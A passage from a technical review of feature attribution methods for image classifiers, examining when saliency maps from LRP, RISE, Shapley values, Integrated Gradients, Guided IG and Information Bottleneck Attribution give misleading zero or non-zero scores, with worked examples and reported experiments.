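An explanation of "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" with (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). After five layers they are about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the two maps are almost the same. In general, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The choice of class can then change only the map's scale, which plotting usually removes.

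Sixt and colleagues compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class on 200 photographs. For the affected methods, the two maps were almost identical in both VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. These methods included LRP with its most common weighting of positive and negative contributions (α = 2, β = 1), and PatternAttribution, even though it gives a suppressor zero in the linear case. The gradient, LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT did not have the problem. Occlusion cannot have it because it uses no backward pass.

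The affected methods tend to highlight outlines, which does not match what was known in 2019 about how such networks classify images. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network classified a cat's shape filled with elephant texture as an elephant. With these methods, a fence behind a dog can score highly just because it has edges. A low score is equally poor evidence of irrelevance, since the region may just be smooth.

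### The offset of random masks

Methods that use only the network's output avoid these backward passes, but they can have a background score of their own. RISE covers the image with many random masks and records the class's probability for each. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, sets out the procedure:

1. Draw a coarse grid in which each cell is visible with probability p and hidden otherwise.
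2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, blurring the borders between cells, and shift it by a random amount.
3. Multiply the image by this mask and run the network to get an output S.
4. Multiply the mask by S/p, and average the results over all N masks.

The score of pixel i is therefore

Rᵢ = (1/N) · Σₘ Sₘ · Mₘ(i) / p,

where Mₘ(i) is 1 if mask m shows the pixel and 0 if it hides it. With enough masks, this approaches the average output over the masks that show pixel i. If the pixel is irrelevant and its visibility is independent of that of the relevant pixels, showing it makes no difference, so its score is the average output over all masks.

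Suppose an object is visible in half of the masks, and the output is 0.8 when it is visible and 0 when it is not. The object's pixels score 0.8, but the irrelevant pixels score 0.4, even though they don't affect the output. If a model always outputs 0.9, every pixel scores 0.9. RISE in this form therefore violates the dummy axiom.

Subtracting the average output corrects the offset. The irrelevant pixels now score 0 and the object's pixels 0.4. The new score has a simple meaning, because

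E[S | shown] − E[S] = (1 − p) · (E[S | shown] − E[S | hidden]).

The corrected score is therefore (1 − p) times the average change in output from showing the pixel instead of hiding it. In the example, this change is 0.8 and p is 0.5, so the score is 0.4. Pixels that lower the output for the class now get negative scores.

Rescaling the map so that its lowest score becomes 0 is not an equivalent correction, because if some region counts against the class, that region gets the score of 0 and irrelevant pixels still have positive scores.

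Even the correct subtraction does not bring every irrelevant pixel to zero. A background pixel next to the object often shares a cell with it, so the two tend to be visible together and the background pixel gets part of the object's score. Random sampling also adds error, which in the example would scatter the corrected scores of irrelevant pixels around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.018 for 1,000 masks and 0.006 for 10,000. Sakowicz found that maps from very fine grids, with more than about 12 cells per side, were noisy unless made with over 10,000 masks.

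### Credit for an unused copy

With the conditional value function, Shapley values can also give a score to a feature that the model never uses, and subtracting a constant will not correct it. This value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average output over the inputs in the data that share the known values. Let f = x₁, let x₂ always equal x₁ in the data, and let both have a mean of 0. At the input (1, 1), knowing either feature reveals the other:

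- v(∅) = 0
- v({1}) = 1
- v({2}) = 1
- v({1, 2}) = 1

These values are the same as in the OR example, so each feature again scores 0.5. This time, x₂ gets half of the credit even though the model does not use it. With nine unused copies instead of one, all ten features would score 0.1, and the map would not show which one the model uses.

An unused feature that is an imperfect copy of the used one gets a lower score. If x₁ and x₂ are Gaussian with equal variances and a correlation of r, knowing that x₂ is 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to r. The unused feature x₂ then scores r/2 and the used feature x₁ scores 1 − r/2. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and certain objects appear in certain scenes, so water around a boat could get a non-zero score just because it makes a boat more likely.

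The marginal value function gives v({2}) = 0, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent.

The conditional version never relies on unrealistic inputs, which is the argument for it. Learning that the model ignores x₂ requires testing it on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the data contain none. On the data, f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 behave identically, so the conditional version gives them the same scores. These scores are reasonable if the goal is to find which features carry the information behind a prediction, but the 0.5 for x₂ is wrong if the goal is to find which inputs the model uses.

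### The watermark experiment

In a 2019 example, an LRP map highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the network had learned to rely on the watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues tested whether such a highlight shows what a network has learned.

They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three training sets. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each class, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each set, then computed attribution maps for every test picture with and without the watermark.

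Their measure was the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole image. A value of 1 means the two averages are equal. The table gives the averages for cat pictures; those for dogs are similar. The last two rows, included for comparison, do not use a network. The edge filter, a Laplace filter, compares each pixel with its four neighbours, and the brightness row uses the pixel values as scores.

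| Method | Watermark shown, a clue in training | Watermark shown, balanced in training | Watermark shown, absent in training | No watermark shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| LRP (αβ-rule) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
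| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark whenever it was in the picture. Its presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation (R²) in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had helped predict the class in training or had been balanced across classes explained at most 3%.

The 3% applies only to that comparison. Across all three training sets, training explained between 8% and 31% of the variation, and between balanced and absent watermarks it explained up to 33% for deconvolution. Training affected the maps mainly because watermarks got the highest scores in networks trained without them. Someone who took a high score as a sign that a network had learned to use the watermark would therefore most suspect the networks that could not have learned it.

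The networks differed much more than their maps did. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability, given here as a percentage, that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Training set | Tested with watermark as a clue | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark a clue | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
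| Watermark balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row clearly relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the class. A missing watermark was also evidence for "cat" in these networks. Yet in pictures without a watermark, their maps gave the area where it would have been little more than its average share.

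Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mostly on how visually striking a region is, and that the model plays a minor role. Their results support this if relevance means that a feature was informative in training, but they are weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the network. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when half of the pictures of each class had one, so adding the watermark must have changed some of their outputs. It fell further, to 84.7, when most of the watermarked pictures were dogs, which suggests that the watermark pushed these networks towards "cat". The watermark was therefore relevant to them in the functional sense, and some of the high score in the fourth column of the first table may be correct.

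That defence is harder to make for the networks trained with balanced watermarks. Their AUROC was nearly the same on all three test sets, but the watermark still received about 1.2 to 1.8 times its share in their maps. AUROC can stay stable even when individual outputs change, and these networks may have used the watermark as a suppressor. Comparing each picture's output with and without the watermark would be a more direct test.

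Using absolute scores also limits the conclusion. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a network that has learned the clue, but it might count for or against "dog" in another network. Signed maps might have distinguished the two networks. The experiment also used one type of small convolutional network, with the attribution methods at their default settings.

To find out what made the watermark stand out, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same pictures with the pixel values reversed, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The networks performed about as well as before. An edge filter gives the same result under either encoding, so methods that tend to trace edges should still highlight the watermark, and deconvolution and the αβ-rule did. Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients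 did too, except in the networks trained without watermarks, where it showed no visible shift.

A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, also suggested that the scores depend on the size of the input values. Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness channel a larger share of importance when a picture was brightened and a smaller share when it was darkened.

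The formulas of these methods make such a dependence likely. Integrated Gradients (with a reference of zeros) and the ε-rule both multiply by the pixel's value, so a pixel encoded as zero gets a score of zero, however strongly the network responds to it. Black pixels are zero in the usual encoding, and white pixels are zero in the reversed one.

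## How does the reference input set the zero point?

The Integrated Gradients formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between a pixel's value in the input and in the reference input, so any pixel that matches the reference automatically scores zero. Black pixels therefore get an automatic zero only when the reference is black, and a different reference gives it to pixels with other values.

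### False zeros

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and that a network's logit for "black cat" is

f(x₁, x₂) = 4 − 4x₁ + 0·x₂.

A dark first pixel is evidence for the class, and the second pixel doesn't affect the output. The input (0, 0.7) gives an output of 4.

- With a black reference, (0, 0), x₁ scores (0 − 0) · (−4) = 0 and x₂ scores (0.7 − 0) · 0 = 0.
- With a white reference, (1, 1), x₁ scores (0 − 1) · (−4) = 4 and x₂ scores (0.7 − 1) · 0 = 0.

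The score of x₂ is zero under every reference, because its gradient is zero everywhere. The zero for x₁ is a false zero, since turning that pixel white would reduce the logit from 4 to 0. A completeness check does not reveal this, because the black reference also has an output of 4, so the scores should sum to 0, and they do.

Trying a second reference can show that a feature with a zero score does affect the output, but zero scores under a few references don't prove that a feature is irrelevant. For a smooth model, that conclusion follows only if the feature scores zero under every possible reference.

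*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the effect in a photograph of a killer whale, where the map leaves out the black parts of the animal. It also describes a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were 0 and the reference were all zeros, blood sugar would get no credit for the high predicted risk, although such a level would be fatal. The problem is milder for pixels that are dark but not black, though a pixel with a brightness of 0.05 still gets only a twentieth of its average gradient.

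Sundararajan and colleagues intended absent features to score zero. The trouble is that the number 0 has to represent both "absent" and "black".

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the black image. They argue that people and networks both interpret images through pixel values, for which zero is the implicit starting point. But whether zero means black depends on the encoding. In Clark and colleagues' reversed encoding, an all-zero input is a white image. Cui and Fan also acknowledge that a black image is not neutral for a network, because an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for it, so they measure outputs relative to those values instead of zero.

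### What zero means under other references

A map from Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference, so the choice of reference determines the comparison. In weather forecasting, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) suggests that the reference could be the average for the time of year, another forecast or another run of the same model, depending on the purpose of the explanation.

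Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives for images. The table applies them to the black pixel x₁ in the example above.

| Reference | Where it produces false zeros | Score of x₁ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | black pixels | 0 | "black" and "absent" look the same |
| Blurred copy of the input | pixels that match their surroundings | 0 inside a large black area | favours edges and fine texture |
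| Uniform random noise | pixels that match the noise by chance | between 0 and 4 | scatters false zeros over the map |
| Maximum distance (each pixel becomes black or white, whichever is further away) | none from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ | 4 | the reference reveals much of the input |
| Average over training images | pixels near their average value, if the model is linear | 2, if the average is 0.5 | slow, and can give high scores to the background |

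Blurring is an intuitive way to remove information from a picture because it removes detail. But the middle of a whale's black flank is still black after blurring, so its score is still zero. The maximum-distance reference avoids this because it differs from the input by at least 0.5 at every pixel. However, it looks like a harsh negative of the photograph, so the score no longer measures how the input differs from an absence of information.

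With uniform noise, a mid-grey pixel has a 10% chance of a reference value within 0.05 of its own. Averaging the maps from many random references removes these accidental zeros. Expected Gradients does this with training images as references:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where x′ is a random training image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the references.

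But averaging does not always eliminate false zeros. In a linear model, Expected Gradients gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If x₁ in the example averages 0.5 over the training images, a black x₁ scores 2 but a mid-grey x₁ scores 0, so the false zero has moved from black to grey. Averaging over Gaussian noise centred on the input is worse for a linear model, because the positive and negative differences cancel and every feature's expected score is zero.

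A single average input has the same problem. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applied Integrated Gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables, and used the system's mean state as the reference. All three variables received low scores near the centre of the system's range of states.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared references on 1,000 photographs. When they replaced the highest-scoring pixels, the training-data and uniform-noise references did best. The replacement seemed to matter too, since the blurred reference did especially well when the replacement pixels were blurred. When they instead replaced a box around the map's centre of mass, all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. The researchers did not name a best reference.

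### Which training images?

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) reports that Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background, and illustrates this with an example map. This may be because a patch of wall or grass rarely has the same pixel values in another photograph, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula is usually large there, and any irregular gradients produce non-zero scores. The line between two unrelated photographs also passes through mixtures of both, which look like double exposures and are unlike anything in the training data. Some of the score may still be correct, because a network can respond to a background that people consider irrelevant.

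*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that references should not all count equally. It criticises Expected Gradients for ignoring how well each reference suits the input, and proposes weighting them. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) criticises Expected Gradients for needing many forward and backward passes.

*Local Path Integration* restricts the references to training images similar to the input. Its motivating example is a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. With a reference of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) but (10, 6) at (4, 4). The same formula, 3x₁ + x₂, applies at both inputs, but the ranking of the features flips because the line from zero also crosses the region where the other formula applies. To stay within one region, the method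 groups the training images by their logits and draws references from the input's own group.

When the references have logits similar to the input's, completeness forces the scores to sum to a small number, which makes them hard to read as evidence for the class. For instance, a dog's ears may get low scores if every reference is also a dog with ears.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains why a network classified a microscope slide of tissue as containing a tumour, using patches from tumour-free slides as the reference. A score of zero then means that a patch contributes nothing to the difference between this slide and healthy tissue, which is closer to what a pathologist wants to know.

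### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, changed the path instead of the reference. They had found that gradients could remain large along the straight line even where the output hardly changed. These gradients did not fully cancel, so pixels with no bearing on the prediction accumulated scores. Their method avoids large gradients for as long as possible:

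1. Start at the reference and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that do not yet match the input, select the 10% with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
3. Move only these pixels towards their values in the input, and add each pixel's change times its derivative to its score.
4. Recompute the gradient and repeat until every pixel matches the input.

The scores are still complete, and a functionally irrelevant pixel still scores zero. But a pixel that equals the reference never changes value, so with a black reference, the black cat's pixels still score zero even if they are relevant.

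The order in which features move can also create new false zeros. Take f(x) = x₁ + 4x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a reference of zeros. At the start, the derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the guided path moves x₂ first. Moving x₂ has no effect while x₁ is 0, so x₂ scores 0. Then x₁ moves with a derivative of 5 and gets credit for the entire output of 5. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 2. Setting x₂ back to 0 would reduce the output from 5 to 1, so its zero score on the guided path is misleading. A map may therefore be cleaner partly because it gives less credit to features that matter only in combination.

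Kapishnikov and colleagues tested how well the maps matched regions that people had marked. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a pixel inside the marked region scores higher than one outside it. On three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the guided path raised the AUC from 0.63–0.67 to about 0.71. An edge detector, which ignores the network, scored about 0.61.

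On 165 retinal images, however, the guided path reduced the AUC from 0.833 to 0.619, below the edge detector's 0.643. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 fixed points, called anchors, raised the AUC to 0.863. The table shows how the results for one ImageNet network (Inception) and the retina network also depended on the reference.

| Method | ImageNet, black | ImageNet, black and white averaged | ImageNet, two random averaged | Retina, black | Retina, black and white averaged | Retina, two random averaged |
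|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

For ordinary Integrated Gradients, random references gave the best result on the photographs and the worst on the retina images, so a reference that works well for one kind of image may work poorly for another. Maps also score better in this comparison when they cover the marked region, even though the network may rely on a different region.

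Researchers have since tried other ways to reduce noise along the path. One of these, IDGI, weights gradient contributions by the squared gradient, according to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026).

### Recalibration by selecting points

Path methods often give neighbouring pixels in a uniform area scores with opposite signs. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation*, object to the common remedy of taking absolute values, since it changes the order of the pixels. They want a separate reference value for each feature, one that lowers the logit of the class, and they approximate it by selecting points:

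1. Take references from an existing method, such as random noise or training images, and choose points x̃ between each reference and the input.
2. At each point, compute every feature's displacement, xᵢ − x̃ᵢ, and its gradient, ∂f(x̃)/∂x̃ᵢ.
3. Keep the point for feature i only if the product of the two is not negative. To first order, moving the feature from x̃ᵢ to xᵢ then raises the logit or leaves it unchanged.
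4. Average the products that remain and multiply by 2, because evenly spaced points are on average half as far from the input as the reference is.

A cheaper version first averages the gradient along each line, then keeps or rejects the whole reference for each feature.

Yang and colleagues applied the selection to five methods that use several references, including Expected Gradients. They tested the maps on ImageNet photographs with two networks, ResNet-34 and VGG-16, and allowed each method 50 backward passes. Their main measure compares the network's output when only the highest-scoring pixels remain with its output when only the lowest-scoring pixels remain. The selection improved the curves for all five methods, whether the scores kept their signs or were replaced by their absolute values. It also generally improved results on two other tests. In one, they retrained a network on the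 altered images, using the smaller data sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The other, sensitivity-n, compares summed scores with the drop in output when the corresponding pixels are removed.

The signs are consistent because step 3 discards every negative product, but this also changes what a zero score means. In the three-feature model from the first section, 3x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃ at (1, 2, 5), a single reference of zeros makes every displacement of x₂ positive. The gradient for x₂ is −1, so no useful point remains and x₂ scores 0. The recalibrated scores are (3, 0, 0) instead of (3, −2, 0), so x₂ looks irrelevant even though it lowers the output by 2.

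A second reference in which x₂ is 4 would recover it, because the displacements from 4 are negative and their products with the gradient are positive. The score would change from −2 to 2. A positive score would then no longer show that the feature's value supports the class compared with the original reference of zeros.

The selection can also raise background scores. Suppose the products for a pixel of plain wall at four points are 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. They average to zero, but the recalibrated score is twice the average of 0.2 and 0.1, which is 0.3. A functionally irrelevant pixel still scores zero, because all its gradients are zero. But for a pixel with small, irregular gradients, the method removes the negative values that would have cancelled the positive ones. Yang and colleagues prove results about the factor of 2 and about efficient sampling, but not that unimportant pixels score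 zero. Despite its name, the method does not calibrate a map so that zero means irrelevance.

The scores (3, 0, 0) also violate completeness, because they sum to 3 while the output differs from the reference output by only 1. Different features can keep different points, so their scores no longer come from one path between two inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk as a limitation.

### References made for a single prediction

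A suitable reference can make all the scores positive without discarding any points. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend the nearest point to the input on the decision boundary, where the network scores two classes equally, provided it lies within the range of realistic data. The displacement from that point to the input has the same direction as the gradient there, so each feature's displacement and gradient have the same sign.

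If an output of 0 is the boundary in the three-feature model, the nearest boundary point to (1, 2, 5) is (0.7, 2.1, 5). With that point as the reference, the scores are 0.3 · 3 = 0.9, (−0.1) · (−1) = 0.1 and 0, which sum to the output of 1. The score for x₂ is −2 with a reference of zeros, but here it is slightly positive because the value of x₂ is a little lower than 2.1. Both scores are correct for their own reference, although only the second is close to zero.

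In a deep network, the gradient can change sign between the boundary and the input, so positive scores are not guaranteed. Morasso and colleagues tested the idea only on synthetic data. Their most complex dataset had 2,500 simulated brain images, with 53 informative pixels out of 5,290.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the reference by the network's output alone, as a prediction that gives every class the same probability. Starting from the input, it changes the image in small steps that bring the prediction closer to this target, and adds up the gradients of the class's logit along the way. Cui and Fan had rejected this kind of approach because it is difficult to find an input that produces a chosen output. FRInGe's search may still stop before the prediction is uniform, and its scores are complete only relative to the image it has reached. On six ImageNet networks, FRInGe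 improved most clearly on Magnitude Aligned Scoring and was competitive on the other measures.

In medicine, a healthy version of the same image may be the most natural reference. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give the example of oesophageal pressure recordings, where low values can indicate disease. An all-zero reference matches the diseased region and so suppresses its score. They use generative models to produce a plausible, disease-free image that stays close to the patient's own. On three medical data sets, they report that this gives more faithful maps than black, blurred or random references, or Expected Gradients.

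They also prove that if the healthy version differs from the input only in the pixels responsible for the diagnosis, all other pixels score exactly zero. For an imperfect healthy version, they show that the largest possible error in the map is proportional to that version's distance from the perfect one. A closer reference therefore lowers the maximum error, but it can still give a worse map in a particular case.

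Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the reference scores exactly zero even if the network relies on it. For example, let f(x) = 4x₁x₂, where x₁ is a lesion and x₂ is the surrounding tissue. The input is (1, 1), with an output of 4, and the reference is the healthy version (0, 1), with an output of 0. Integrated Gradients gives 4 to the lesion and 0 to the tissue, which is a sensible account of how this patient differs from a healthy one. Yet deleting the tissue would also reduce the output from 4 to 0.

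## Can a score near zero guarantee that a region is not needed?

Integrated Gradients can give a pixel a score of zero without testing whether the network needs it. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues built this test into Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA) in *Restricting the Flow* (2020). IBA replaces as much of a hidden layer as possible with noise while trying to preserve the network's prediction. Regions that become pure noise score zero, and Schulz and colleagues guarantee that the network does not need them to predict the class. The guarantee has conditions that a reader cannot check from the heatmap alone.

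### Replacing activations with noise

IBA works on a trained network and leaves its weights unchanged. Let R be the activations of one layer for one image. IBA inserts a "bottleneck" after this layer, which passes on

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged, and if λ is 0, noise replaces it entirely. The noise ε is Gaussian, with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ that the activation has across many images, which keeps the inputs to later layers in their usual range.

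The method chooses the values of λ that minimise

L = L_CE + β · L_I.

L_CE is the cross-entropy, −ln P_c, where P_c is the probability of the class when the later layers receive Z instead of R. L_I estimates how much information Z retains about R, and β sets the price of that information. The procedure for one image is:

1. Start with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, so that almost everything passes.
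2. Make ten copies of the image, add different noise to each copy's activations, and run the rest of the network.
3. Adjust λ to reduce the loss, and repeat for ten steps in total.
4. At each position in the layer, add up the information retained in all channels, then enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Schulz and colleagues also blur λ during optimisation, because pooling and strided convolutions skip parts of their input and would otherwise produce a grid pattern in the map. The blur can leave some information at irrelevant positions next to an object.

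They call this version the Per-Sample Bottleneck. In a second version, the Readout Bottleneck, another network learns from the whole training set to predict λ, so new images need no optimisation. They recommend the Per-Sample Bottleneck, which performed better.

### Scores in bits

For a given activation r, Z has a Gaussian distribution with mean λr + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. Its score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between this distribution and pure noise, which is zero only if the two are identical. If r lies a standard deviations from its mean, the score in bits is

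D = [−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²a² − 1)/2] / ln 2.

For a = 2 and λ = 0.5, this is (0.693 + 0.125)/0.693, or about 1.18 bits.

| λ | Activation at its mean | Activation two standard deviations from its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |

The score is zero only if λ is 0, whatever the activation's value. An activation equal to its mean therefore does not automatically score zero, unlike a pixel that matches the reference input in Integrated Gradients. The divergence is also never negative, so the channels' values cannot cancel to zero when summed.

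### Why the estimate is an upper bound

The quantity that L_I estimates is the mutual information between R and Z, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I[R; Z] = E_R[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z))].

P(Z) is the distribution of Z over all images. Computing it would require an integral over every possible set of activations, so Schulz and colleagues substitute Q(Z), which treats the activations as independent Gaussians with their usual means and variances. The substitution splits the logarithm inside the divergence into two parts:

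log[p(z|r) / p(z)] = log[p(z|r) / q(z)] − log[p(z) / q(z)].

Averaging over R and Z gives

I[R; Z] = L_I − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, I[R; Z] ≤ L_I.

Suppose one activation is Gaussian and λ is 0.5 for every image. L_I is 0.64 bits, but the mutual information is only 0.50 bits. If the layer contains two identical copies of the activation, each with its own noise, L_I doubles to 1.28 bits while the mutual information rises to just 0.79 bits, because the second copy mostly repeats the first. Such overestimates can make an unneeded region look informative, but they cannot give a score of zero to a region that provides information.

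Mutual information is an average over images, so the guarantee for a single image's heatmap rests on a more direct argument. Where λ is 0, the later layers received only noise, and the network still predicted the class.

### The experiments of 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One test used 11,849 photographs in which the box around the object covered less than a third of the picture. If the box contained n pixels, a method's result was the share of its n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside the box.

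The degradation test divided each image into square tiles and replaced them one at a time with a constant value, starting with the highest-scoring tiles in one run and the lowest-scoring tiles in another. With a good map, the class probability should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so the test measures the area between the two probability curves.

| Test | Network | Best IBA result | Best other method |
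|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels inside the box | ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.468 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Pixels inside the box | VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.441 (LRP) |
| Degradation, 8-by-8 tiles | ResNet-50 | 0.573 | 0.565 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Degradation, 14-by-14 tiles | ResNet-50 | 0.573 | 0.577 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Degradation, 8-by-8 tiles | VGG-16 | 0.582 | 0.555 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Degradation, 14-by-14 tiles | VGG-16 | 0.585 | 0.576 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |

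In the box test, where random scores achieved 0.167, IBA beat the next-best method by 0.152 on both networks. Its margins in the degradation test were much smaller, and GuidedGrad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, beat it in one setting. Schulz and colleagues had also tuned IBA on the degradation measure, but ran the other methods with their inventors' suggested settings. The box test is therefore stronger evidence that IBA finds objects, though neither test checks whether a score of zero is correct.

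Sensitivity-n measures how well summed scores correlate with the drop in the logit. With masks made of 8-by-8 tiles, IBA did best on this metric once the masks covered more than about 2% of the pixels. Every method scored too low for a clear comparison when the masks were made of single pixels.

### When the prediction does not survive

A region's zero score shows that the network can do without it only if the network still predicts the class after the noise is added. With a high β, the loss can be lower when the noise blocks information the network needs for that prediction. Suppose the network gives the class a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the layer contains only noise. The cross-entropy is then about 6.9 and the information term is 0. With β = 1000/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer, letting through an average of 0.01 bits per activation adds about 6.9 to the loss,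 so the optimisation may let almost nothing through.

Schulz and colleagues observed this failure on ResNet-50. When β was 1000/k or more, the map was uniform and the probability of the correct class was 0. The table shows how often the network's top answer was correct at lower values of β. Without a bottleneck, it was correct 76.0% of the time.

| β | Per-Sample Bottleneck | Readout Bottleneck |
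|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

A map should therefore come with the class probability that remains after the noise is added. This matters even at settings that usually work. With β = 10/k, which Schulz and colleagues used for the Readout Bottleneck, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, so the noise must have changed some of the predictions that the maps were meant to explain.

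For a zero score to show that a region is unnecessary for the network's decision, the map must also explain the class that the network actually predicted. The Per-Sample Bottleneck has high accuracy because its loss rewards the correct class, so the optimisation can place noise over evidence for other classes and turn a wrong answer into the right one. Suppose a network classifies a picture of a dog and a ball as "tennis ball". A map for "dog" could give the ball a score of zero because hiding the ball removes evidence against "dog", even though removing the ball would change the network's decision.

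A region with a score near zero may still be evidence against the class. IBA's scores are never negative, so a zero can mean either that the region had no effect or that the prediction was stronger without it. Grad-CAM's zeros are ambiguous in the same way.

A region whose score is near zero, but not exactly zero, may still be needed. IBA computes λ with a sigmoid function, which never reaches exactly 0, so some information always passes. At 0.01 bits per pixel, a background of 10,000 pixels could transmit up to 100 bits, and about 10 bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 classes. This upper bound may greatly overstate the amount actually transmitted, but the heatmap's colour alone is not enough to rule out a useful contribution. A direct check is to set λ to exactly 0 throughout the region, draw new noise and see whether the network still predicts the class.

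### Unnecessary regions may still be used

Schulz and colleagues state that the network might still use a zero-scored region when no noise is added. In the OR example, the optimal solution keeps one feature and replaces the other. Similarly, in a picture of two dogs, IBA may discard the evidence from one of them. Because the optimisation uses random noise, maps can also vary slightly from run to run.

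IBA still has an advantage over occlusion, whose zeros hold only for each feature separately. IBA adds noise to all the unneeded positions at once, so if the network still makes the same prediction, it can do without the whole zero-scored area, at least when this kind of noise replaces it.

A near-zero IBA score is a weaker guarantee than formal irrelevance, because IBA finds only one set of activations that is enough for the prediction and tests that set against samples of noise instead of every possible replacement.

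In medicine, a map that shows only enough evidence for the diagnosis may leave out part of the disease. Demir, Irmakci and colleagues applied IBA to CT scans of lungs with COVID-19 in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2021). Four physicians compared IBA's maps with Grad-CAM's on 30 scans and preferred IBA's in most cases. However, the researchers found that IBA tended to underestimate the area that contributed to the diagnosis, and they attributed this to the pressure to minimise information.

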